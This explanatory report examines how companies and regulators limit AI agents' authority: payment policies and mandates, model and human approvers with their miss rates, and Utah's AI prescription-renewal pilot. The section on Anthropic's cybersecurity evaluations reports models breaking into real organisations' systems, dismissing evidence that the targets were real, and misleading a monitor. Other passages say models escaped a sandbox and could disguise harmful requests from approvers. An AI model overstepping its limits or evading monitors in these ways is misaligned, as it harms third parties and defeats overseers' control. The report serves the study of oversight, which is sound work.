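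Written instructions can still help. OpenCode used the token it had found in all five runs without a rules file, but in five runs with the file it tried to use one only once, and the gate blocked it. So few runs prove little, but they are a reason to use instructions to reduce bad attempts and software to stop the rest. IMDA similarly prefers fixed rules for high-risk actions, but accepts that a model may be better at recognising harms that are hard to define, such as offensive content.

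### Policies that software can check

A list of permitted tools is too coarse for most allocations, because an agent can use the same payment tool to pay a genuine supplier or a thief. A policy language lets a company write conditions on each call, and ordinary software checks them before the call goes through. For the accounts-payable agent, the policy would contain the conditions already set for routine payments: the daily limits, the match with the order and the 30-day wait after an account changes. The software refuses any call that no rule allows, or sends it to an approver.

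People can write such a policy for work that repeats. For tasks that nobody can predict, a model can write one each time. Progent, which Shi and colleagues published in 2025, takes this approach, as Sharma and colleagues describe it:

1. A model reads the user's request and writes a list of the tools the task needs and the arguments each may have.
2. Ordinary software checks every call against the list.
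3. As the tools return results, the model updates the list, for example by limiting a tool to the record the agent has just read.

The software applies the list strictly, but the model can write a bad list. In Ajar's rent task, the agent has to raise a standing payment to $1,200, but Progent's policy also allowed the agent to set it to one cent. CaMeL, which separates planning from reading untrusted text, refused both amounts, so the agent could not complete the task.

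#### How much access defences leave open

Sharma and colleagues found that all five defences they tested left open a good deal of access that the tasks did not need, as the harm-weighted leakage scores show:

| Control | Leakage |
|---|---|
| Allow the tools each task needs, with any arguments | 36% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30% |
| Progent, CaMeL, AC4A and Permission Assistant | 8–13% |
| Allow only the exact calls in the answer key | 0.2% |

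The last row shows that the tasks can be completed without the remaining leakage, although no real system has the answer key. The first row shows why limits on arguments matter. Auto mode's score is high partly because it is designed to block destructive, irreversible or out-of-bounds actions, which it does with a model, and not to write a policy for each task. Sharma and colleagues also scored it on fewer actions than the others.

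Updating the policy during a task helps Progent limit leakage, which rose from 10% to 16% without the updates. But the updates depend on a model that reads the tools' results, so text planted in those results might influence them.

Defences also refused actions that the tasks allowed. With the stronger of two models, CaMeL refused about 41% of these actions, Progent 23% and Permission Assistant 9%. A company that judged defences only by leakage could end up with an agent that is safe because it can do very little.

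These scores are approximate because the benchmark's own checks confirmed only 27% of the labels that marked an action as needed or unneeded, and the researchers' rules supplied the rest. Two runs of the same defence on identical input also disagreed on 2% to 9% of the actions. For recurring work such as paying invoices, a company should therefore have a person review the policy once and then keep using it, instead of asking a model for a new one every day.

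### Signed payment mandates

An outside seller or bank that receives a request from a company's agent needs evidence that somebody authorised the payment, and the company's own policy does not help with this. A payment mandate provides that evidence in a digitally signed record of what the agent may buy or pay. Anyone can check the signature, which becomes invalid if someone changes the amount after signing.

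In September 2025, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, a design for such mandates. A user who is present for the purchase signs a mandate for the exact goods and price. If the agent will buy something later, the user signs the conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and an expiry date. A finance director could use this second kind of mandate to authorise up to $5,000 of printer supplies from one seller this month.

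Companies have not settled on one way for agents to trade. IMDA lists separate commerce protocols from OpenAI, Alipay and Google, so a business that sells to agents may have to support several.

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses the same idea for its own payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director signs an authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. A protected area of the computer's hardware checks every action and blocks any that the authorisation doesn't allow. Salaries and bank details stay in that protected area, so an attacker who manipulates the agent cannot make it reveal them.

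The transfer limit is the total of base salaries plus a margin. With a 10% margin on a $500,000 payroll, the agent could wrongly approve up to $50,000 of expenses without exceeding the limit, so it also needs separate limits on expense claims. A mandate proves that someone authorised a payment within certain limits, but the payment could still be wrong.

### When the boundary is not where people think it is

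Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three, which the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In August the company found the fourth incident, from January, among runs this review had missed.

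In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computers. It was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it could not abort its task.

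Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It revised that view in September after finding that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers edited the record of Mythos 5's run to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Its reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's newer monitors into accepting that the environment was simulated. An organisation therefore cannot rely on an agent, or on a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, to notice a missing boundary.

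The conditions were unusual because the models had orders to attack and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. But the mistake about the boundary could happen anywhere. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until July, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had contacted by then had not noticed the intrusions. Dhuri's experiment had a similar fault on a smaller scale, in which every agent was accidentally given access keys for four AI companies' services. One agent printed all the keys, but no agent misused them.

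Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one safeguard, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, keep access keys outside the sandbox and monitor runs as they happen. Instructions should also state limits as orders, such as "do not use the internet", instead of claiming that no connection exists. But checking the configuration would not catch every problem. In the OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's review, models escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

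An allocation that assumes an agent cannot do something should therefore include a test of that assumption. Before the accounts-payable agent starts work, a tester can use its credentials to try the following on a copy of the company's systems:

| Attempt | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Pay a valid invoice for $4,000 | The payment goes through |
| Pay the same supplier $3,000 twice in one day, for two valid invoices | The second payment fails |
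| Pay an account that changed ten days ago | The payment fails |
| Change a supplier's bank details | The change fails |
| Contact an outside website that is not on the permitted list | The connection fails |

The live systems may have different settings from the copy, so the company should test them too, using attempts that do no harm if they succeed. For example, the tester could try to pay one cent into a new bank account that belongs to the company but is not in the supplier register. If the payment goes through, the company knows that the limit does not work.

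## Approval by people and by models

A $5,000 payment limit does not stop a company from paying a $4,000 invoice for goods it did not want. Where fixed rules are not enough, an organisation can have a person or model (an approver) allow or block a proposed action before it takes effect. Users originally approved coding agents' actions themselves, but during 2026 the agents' makers moved much of this work to models.

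### What a 93% approval rate shows

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. The figure had risen to 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Most of a coding agent's commands are harmless, and if 3% were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 97%. Measuring how well people review requires knowing which requests they should have refused.

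In a test described in the August article, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands. Their refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic approver blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers' own files were not at risk, so they had less reason to read carefully than a developer working on a live system. Anthropic also sells the product that the comparison favours. The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, although testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

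People refuse more often when they have something readable to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, though some rejections may reflect taste more than danger. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial products show only a single-line raw command. Zhong and colleagues link such uninformative requests to 31 of their 290 reports of damaged or leaked files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

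Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either switched off all permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than from growing trust. A clerk's long record of approving an agent's payments is therefore weak evidence that the agent deserves more authority.

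### Why reviewers stop checking

Automation complacency means checking a machine less carefully because it is usually right. According to Ghanem, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that it affected experts as well as novices and that training and instructions did little to prevent it. People were less vigilant when the automation was consistently reliable than when its reliability varied.

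Reviewers may also put in less effort because checking rarely seems worthwhile. *Who Should Do What?*, a theoretical paper from 2025, models a reviewer who finds checking burdensome and adjusts their effort to the AI's accuracy. Suppose the accounts-payable agent's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the clerk responds by catching only 40% of errors instead of 90%. The share of payments with an undetected error then rises from 0.5% to 0.6%, even though the agent makes fewer errors. The paper relies on mathematics and numerical experiments, so it doesn't show how often real reviewers behave this way.

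One possible remedy is to let people set rules in advance instead of deciding about each action. Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) with 113 people without a professional software background. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another relied on a model's review. A third group set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

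The group that set rules blocked the smallest share of overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action and 14.5 points less than the group with a model reviewer. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. A company should therefore choose "never" for actions an agent never needs, such as changing bank details.

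Yan's figures imply that people asked to approve every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, far more than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's participants faced only 18 requests, more than a third of which were overreach, so they had frequent reminders to pay attention, unlike a clerk who sees one bad payment in a thousand.

### Conditions for a real review

An organisation can measure whether its reviewers are in a position to catch errors. These conditions come from Ghanem's list:

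| Condition | What to measure | In accounts payable |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Usual review time against the time a competent person needs | The clerk has two minutes for each payment before the bank's cut-off |
| Competence | Planted errors the reviewer catches without the agent's help | The clerk can match a part-delivery by hand |
| Information | Requests that omit evidence the reviewer needs | Each request includes the original invoice and order |
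| Independent judgement | Decisions where the reviewer recorded a view first, and how often it differed from the machine's | The clerk chooses "pay" or "hold" before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Vigilance | Planted errors caught, tracked over time | The company adds ten false invoices a month |

Ghanem also wants reviewers to be independent of the team that runs the agent and to have a tested way to halt it.

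A reviewer who reads the machine's answer before recording a judgement may adopt its mistake. Ghanem cites research by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people were less likely to rely on AI uncritically when they had to decide before seeing its answer. Recording a judgement first takes time, so it suits a few important decisions better than hundreds of routine ones.

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since low override rates and short response times may mean that reviewers are approving actions without checking them. The override rate is more informative when compared with the agent's error rate. If an audit finds that 5% of proposed payments are wrong but the clerk rejects only 1%, the clerk is missing at least four out of five errors.

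The company can measure the clerk's miss rate directly by planting false payments, but the payment system has to cancel any that the clerk approves. The company also has to plant enough of them to get a precise estimate. If the clerk misses 10 of 50, the true miss rate could be from about 11% to 33%.

An approval request should be short and make the risk clear. CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, explains complex commands in plain language and describes their side effects, according to IMDA's case study. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests also show whether the user could recover from the action. Since an agent can be wrong about both the side effects and the chance of recovery, the important facts should come from the systems involved. For instance, the bank can supply the company's deadline for cancelling a payment.

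Even a careful reviewer can miss a danger that builds up over several requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing reviewers the combined consequence of the requests. For example, a request to pay a supplier might carry a warning that the money will go to an account the agent asked to change yesterday.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, replaces most requests to the user with a model's decision. It works in five steps:

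1. Claude Code allows tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files. It also follows the user's own permission rules, but suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python command.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because developers can review them through version control.
3. For everything else, including shell commands and web requests, a model makes a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking.
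4. If that check flags the action, the model considers it again with written reasoning and makes the final decision.
5. When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The approver model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent therefore can't argue for its own action, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the approver directly. But the approver also can't check where the agent got a detail, such as the name of the job it wants to cancel.

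Anthropic tested the first check alone and then both checks together:

| Test | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, from 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is the false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

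Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a week and 10 of them are dangerous. At these rates, auto mode would miss about two of the dangerous actions and block about 40 harmless ones. Two misses may be tolerable if a developer can restore the affected files, but not if each one could expose a customer database.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, an accounts payable clerk who asks the agent to sort out a supplier's account has not authorised it to change the supplier's bank details.

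#### Newer results

Anthropic has since improved the approver with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that designed attacks against it. The share of attacks the approver missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. It also missed 11% of the commands planted in the testers' sessions. Because these tests used different cases, they don't show whether the 17% rate has fallen.

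Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The article doesn't report what share of all sessions in each mode was flagged, so the comparison can't show which mode causes less harm overall.

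An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found much higher miss rates on ambiguous requests. It used 128 requests written so that the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. The April version of auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that 37% of the agent's changes were edits to project files, which step 2 allows without review. Among the actions the model did review, it still missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

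These cases were deliberately difficult, so the 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. But they show that an agent can cause harm through a route that its approver never checks. A company should therefore list every way an agent could produce a given effect and make sure a control covers each one.

### Similar approvers from OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most actions in a sandbox and uses a model to review requests to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the reviewing model allowed 713 of the other 720. Codex found a safer method for 4 of the 7 refused actions and had to ask the user about the other 3. Under manual approval, it would have had to ask about all 720.

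The Codex approver missed 9.7% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers sometimes misled it into approving commands. They warn against relying on it to stop a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do harm inside the sandbox.

The code editor Cursor has a similar feature, also called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Its approver can open files before deciding, so it can read a script instead of judging only the command that runs it. The company tested the approver on 6,122 examples from its own developers' work and on artificial dangerous cases.

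These are Cursor's own figures, and they measure convenience better than safety, because an approver that allowed everything would never interrupt anyone. Gomes and McPeak do not give a miss rate, so a company can't tell from their account how much danger remains.

### Caper: judging what a command does

The same command can be safe in one project and destructive in another. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent runs a standard cleaning command before rebuilding a program. The project's own settings determine what the command removes, so in one project it deletes temporary files, and in another it deletes the source code and its history.

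Caper, which Wu and colleagues introduced in October 2026, runs each command before deciding whether to keep the result:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the sandbox where the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with no network connection and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It writes a short report of the effects, including changed files, attempted network connections and any reading of passwords or other protected data.
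4. A separate model compares these effects with the user's request. If it allows them, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six other systems on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which a normal development request can lead to harm. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a seemingly ordinary tool secretly deletes or overwrites files, each paired with a harmless version.

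| Measure | Caper | Six other systems | No approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcomes on SABER | 6.7% | 14.8–21.2% | 19.7% |
| Harmful outcomes on YoloFS-Ext | 7.8% | 35.3–94.1% | 71.6% |

Auto mode had the 14.8% result on SABER and harmful outcomes on 62.7% of the YoloFS-Ext tasks. In this comparison it used an OpenAI model as the approver and another company's model as the agent, so the results don't measure Anthropic's product as sold. But when Wu and colleagues put Caper's approval step into Claude Code and kept the same models, harmful outcomes on YoloFS-Ext fell to 6.9%.

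Observing effects helped mainly by preventing false alarms. Without the effects report, Caper's approver allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. With effects predicted by a model, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. With observed effects, it blocked only 1%.

Caper still made the agent somewhat less useful on SABER, where the agent safely completed 48.6% of tasks with Caper and 57.4% without approval. Approval decisions usually took about three seconds, which is quick enough for most coding work.

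#### What the sandbox cannot cover

Restoring a snapshot can't undo a payment, so Caper could rehearse a payment only with a test system that returned a fake bank confirmation. The rehearsal would show the payment's amount and destination but not how the supplier or the bank would respond.

Caper also observes only one run of each command. A program might behave differently on another day, and an attacker could write one that detects the sandbox, or spread the harm over several innocent-looking commands. Neither benchmark included such an attacker. Caper reviews only shell commands, so catching harmful edits made with a separate file-editing tool requires another control.

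### Do approvers follow permission or only the look of danger?

An action can be forbidden without looking dangerous. For example, an agent may issue a refund while a manager's delegation is in force, but not after the manager withdraws it, and the refund looks identical in both cases. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested whether model approvers notice the difference. For each action, they changed only the evidence of permission, which produced 80 authorised and 80 forbidden requests.

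Two of the eight approvers judged all 160 requests correctly: Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose model, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, which applies a written policy. Qwen3Guard, which looks for harmful content, allowed every authorised request but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Three others allowed 6 to 17 forbidden requests and refused 8 to 15 authorised ones, while NVIDIA's Nemotron allowed 58 forbidden requests. Some models can therefore judge whether a request is authorised when given the evidence, but a filter for dangerous content is a poor substitute for checking authority.

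An approver can block a forbidden action without having judged it correctly. In one run, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to give detailed reasons and let through none of the 80 forbidden requests. It correctly refused only 22 of them, and the other 58 failed because the software could not read its answers. The same problem helped limit it to approving 10 of the 80 authorised requests. When the researchers forced the model to answer in a fixed format, it approved 71 authorised requests and still no forbidden ones.

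Adding a second approver can block far more legitimate work than harm. On another 1,215 requests, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one and wrongly refused ten. Also requiring approval from GPT-OSS Safeguard removed the one wrong approval but blocked 171 more authorised requests. That tradeoff could be worthwhile for transfers of millions of dollars, but not for ordinary refunds.

These 1,215 requests came from formal access rules that ordinary software can apply exactly, and the researchers used that software to produce the correct answers. A company therefore doesn't need a model to approve requests where it can write permission as such a rule. If it does use a model, it has to supply current evidence, because the model can't enforce the withdrawal of a delegation if the withdrawal is missing from its input.

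### Choosing an approver

The best approver for a domain depends on how many actions need approval, how much harm a missed error would cause, and what information the decision requires.

| Approver | Suitable domain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Few actions, severe or permanent errors, and time for a proper check | Changing a supplier's bank details |
| A model | Too many varied actions for people to review, with errors that someone can undo | Running commands on a copy of a software project |
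| Both | Many routine actions and a few severe ones | Developing payment software and releasing it to live systems |
| Neither | Fixed rules can decide, or no approver can judge in time | Routine payments within an action envelope, or permanent actions that cannot wait |

A person is a good choice to approve changes to bank details because the clerk can phone the supplier and get information that the company's records don't contain. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. The advice about unfamiliar code is less convincing, because a user who doesn't know the code may not understand what a command will do. A report of the command's effects, like Caper's, would help such a user more than the command alone.

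When a domain needs approval from both a person and a model, the model should not decide which actions the person sees, because the person would never see the dangerous actions that the model missed. Fixed rules should send every severe kind of action to a person, whatever the model concludes. The person also has to meet the conditions for a real review. In Anthropic's test, the automatic approver missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of them. Their review would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

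If an approver does not respond, the safest default is usually to refuse the action, as IMDA recommends. For example, the accounts-payable agent can hold an unusual payment overnight until a clerk returns. If waiting would cause serious harm, the company should appoint a second approver or leave that work to staff from the start.

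## How regulators grant authority in medicine and road transport

A company can decide for itself how far its accounts-payable agent may act alone, but a regulator must first permit the use of software that diagnoses patients or drives on public roads. Regulators in both sectors have been granting such permissions for years, and in one well-known case a regulator withdrew one.

### IDx-DR: a diagnosis that no clinician reads

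Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and patients often notice nothing until they have lost some sight. Eye specialists can see the damage in photographs, but many people with diabetes never visit a specialist. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that examines these photographs and gives a result without a clinician interpreting them.

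The permission covers a narrow task. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes with one model of camera and upload the images. The software can return only two results (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). If it detects more than mild diabetic retinopathy, the patient should see an eye specialist. If it does not, the patient should be screened again in 12 months. The FDA limited its use to adults with diabetes not already diagnosed with retinopathy, and excluded pregnant patients and people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss. The software does not choose a treatment or look for other eye diseases.

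The evidence came from a trial of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. The researchers compared the software's results with those of expert graders who had more detailed images of the same eyes. Before the trial, the company had set minimum targets of 85% for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the software detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of people without it whom the software clears). The University of Iowa (2018) reported that the software exceeded both. The Hospitalist gives the results as 87.4% sensitivity and 89.5% specificity, although it wrongly describes the condition as mild retinopathy.

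Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease. At those rates, the software refers 175 of the 200 and misses 25. It also refers 84 healthy patients, who lose some time on an unnecessary visit. The 25 missed patients are worse off, because they go home with a reassuring result and no clinician looks at their photographs. The instruction to come back in a year protects them, because retinopathy usually progresses slowly enough for a second screening to catch it if they return.

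The FDA's reporting rules do little for those 25 patients. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, generally within 30 days, and the FDA can order a recall if a device is likely to cause serious harm. But a missed diagnosis can't be reported until someone notices it, so regulators have to rely mainly on the trial to detect errors of this kind.

### Approving changes in advance

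A permission based on a trial applies to the version tested. The manufacturer of IDx-DR had to apply again to sell version 2.3, which the FDA cleared in June 2022. According to Innolitics' *K213037*, the company ran the new version on data from the original trial instead of recruiting new patients, and got a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%. Reusing stored cases makes an update much cheaper to test, but the method becomes less reliable with each reuse because developers can end up fitting the software to those cases.

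Applying for every update is slow, so in December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a range of later changes together with the device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes.
2. A protocol for making and testing each change, including the data to use, the results the new version has to achieve and the way it will reach users.
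3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and together.

For software like IDx-DR, a plan might cover support for a second camera. The manufacturer would photograph a set number of patients with both cameras and release the update, without applying again, only if sensitivity and specificity stayed above fixed minimums. A version that diagnosed glaucoma would need a new application, because a plan cannot cover a change in what the device is for.

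The FDA reviews the test in advance, and the manufacturer then runs it and decides whether the update passed. This works if the pass mark is a number that someone else could check later. A plan that promised "comparable performance" would let the manufacturer decide what counts as comparable.

### Utah's prescription renewals

IDx-DR recommends a visit to a specialist. An AI system in Utah goes further and prepares prescriptions for pharmacies to fill. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for a company for a limited time while it collects data. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it needs the agreement of the agency that regulates the industry to do this. For prescriptions, that is the Division of Professional Licensing.

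The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic, a company that runs an online health assistant. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title, and the service opened in January 2026. The AI may renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose.

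#### Which drugs and which checks

The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamins and antihistamines to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The list excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) adds that it also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for thyroid disease. The memorandum names kidney tests as relevant to metformin and mentions thyroid tests among the useful information in a patient's full record.

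A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label.
2. The software matches the name and drug, then queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
3. The AI asks about the condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
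4. It either recommends renewal or refers the patient to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point.
5. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic physician.

The physicians' part shrinks as the number of patients grows:

| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
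| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | A monthly sample of 5–10%, with a quarterly analysis of referred cases |

The agreement lists what is measured at each stage, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. A second agreement, with the company Legion, covers psychiatric drugs and includes pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests (at most 4 disagreements) and more than 99% of the next 1,000 (at most 9).

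#### Reporting, liability and withdrawal

Every month, Doctronic must give the state its numbers of renewals and refusals, its rates of agreement with physicians, any complaints and a random sample of cases. It must also report any harm it learns of. Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, after which the ordinary licensing rules apply to the company again. Ending the agreement is quick, but it stops only future renewals, so somebody would still have to contact patients already taking the drugs.

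Patients keep their right to sue, but the state gives up the power to discipline a Doctronic physician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, as long as that physician had no direct contact with the patient. Lawsuits against the company therefore have to replace the usual professional sanction. In May the office found that Doctronic's terms of service undermined such lawsuits by stating that the company could not be held liable for malpractice and by capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists updated liability terms among the later improvements.

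In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says courts have not settled whether an AI company bears the responsibility a prescribing doctor would, mostly because nobody has yet brought them the question. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

#### What the first five months showed

The state published results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* report the same main figures. For every 1,000 requests, they work out roughly like this:

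| The AI's decision | Requests | Physicians' view |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | The first reviewer agreed with 655 and wanted more information on 65 |
| Refer to a physician | 280 | The reviewer agreed with 193 and thought 87 overly cautious |

A second physician reviewed the renewals for which the first had wanted more information, and usually decided there was already enough. At least one physician supported 97% of the AI's renewals.

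The 97% figure is generous because only the disputed cases got a second opinion, which could only raise the AI's score. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer might not have known to ask about it. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

Neither 91% nor 97% agreement would meet Legion's first threshold of 98%, but that threshold may be the wrong one. According to the state's slides, clinicians agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other, which suggests that few human doctors would reach 98% either. Agreement can also be high because reviewers seldom object, and planting errors for them to catch would reveal this.

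The early safety evidence was good but limited. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no reports of serious incidents about three months after launch. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when a user tries to mislead the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had planned to measure most of them in later stages.

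#### The physicians' objections

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision because somebody has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the drug still works. They said patients who skip this check can stay on an outdated treatment for years. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, had already told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk.

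The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and a physician was still approving every renewal. Officials also pointed out that the board is advisory, and offered the board a part in reviewing the data. The two sides later set up a joint working group.

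That reply answers an objection to stage one, but the physicians worry mainly about stage three. The American College of Physicians (2026) argued in June that agreement rates do not by themselves show that a tool is safe to work alone. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence on missed problems, wrong refusals and effects on disadvantaged patients before the state removes prior review.

The state's better argument is that the AI should be compared with how refills are handled now. According to the May memorandum, covering doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records, without the prescriber. The memorandum also cites an estimate linking 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. An AI renewal based on a careful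 questionnaire may well be safer than a doctor's hurried approval or no medicine at all.

The memorandum acknowledges a weakness in this comparison. A pharmacist can see the patient and may remember them, and an emergency doctor can examine them. The AI has only the dispensing record and the patient's typed answers, and missing information matters most in long-term illness. The office considered requiring access to the patient's full health record or a free video visit, but decided against it because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and the service might help them most. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records and note the reason when they decline.

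The physicians changed the drug list. The office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and the state's slides report that one drug has come off. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the office proposed asking patients about bleeding before every refill, sending any "yes" to a physician, and requiring a visit at about 90 days. For the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone, it wanted a recent blood test. The office was in effect setting the AI's authority for each class of drug instead of for renewals as a whole.

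#### Where the pilot stood in late 2026

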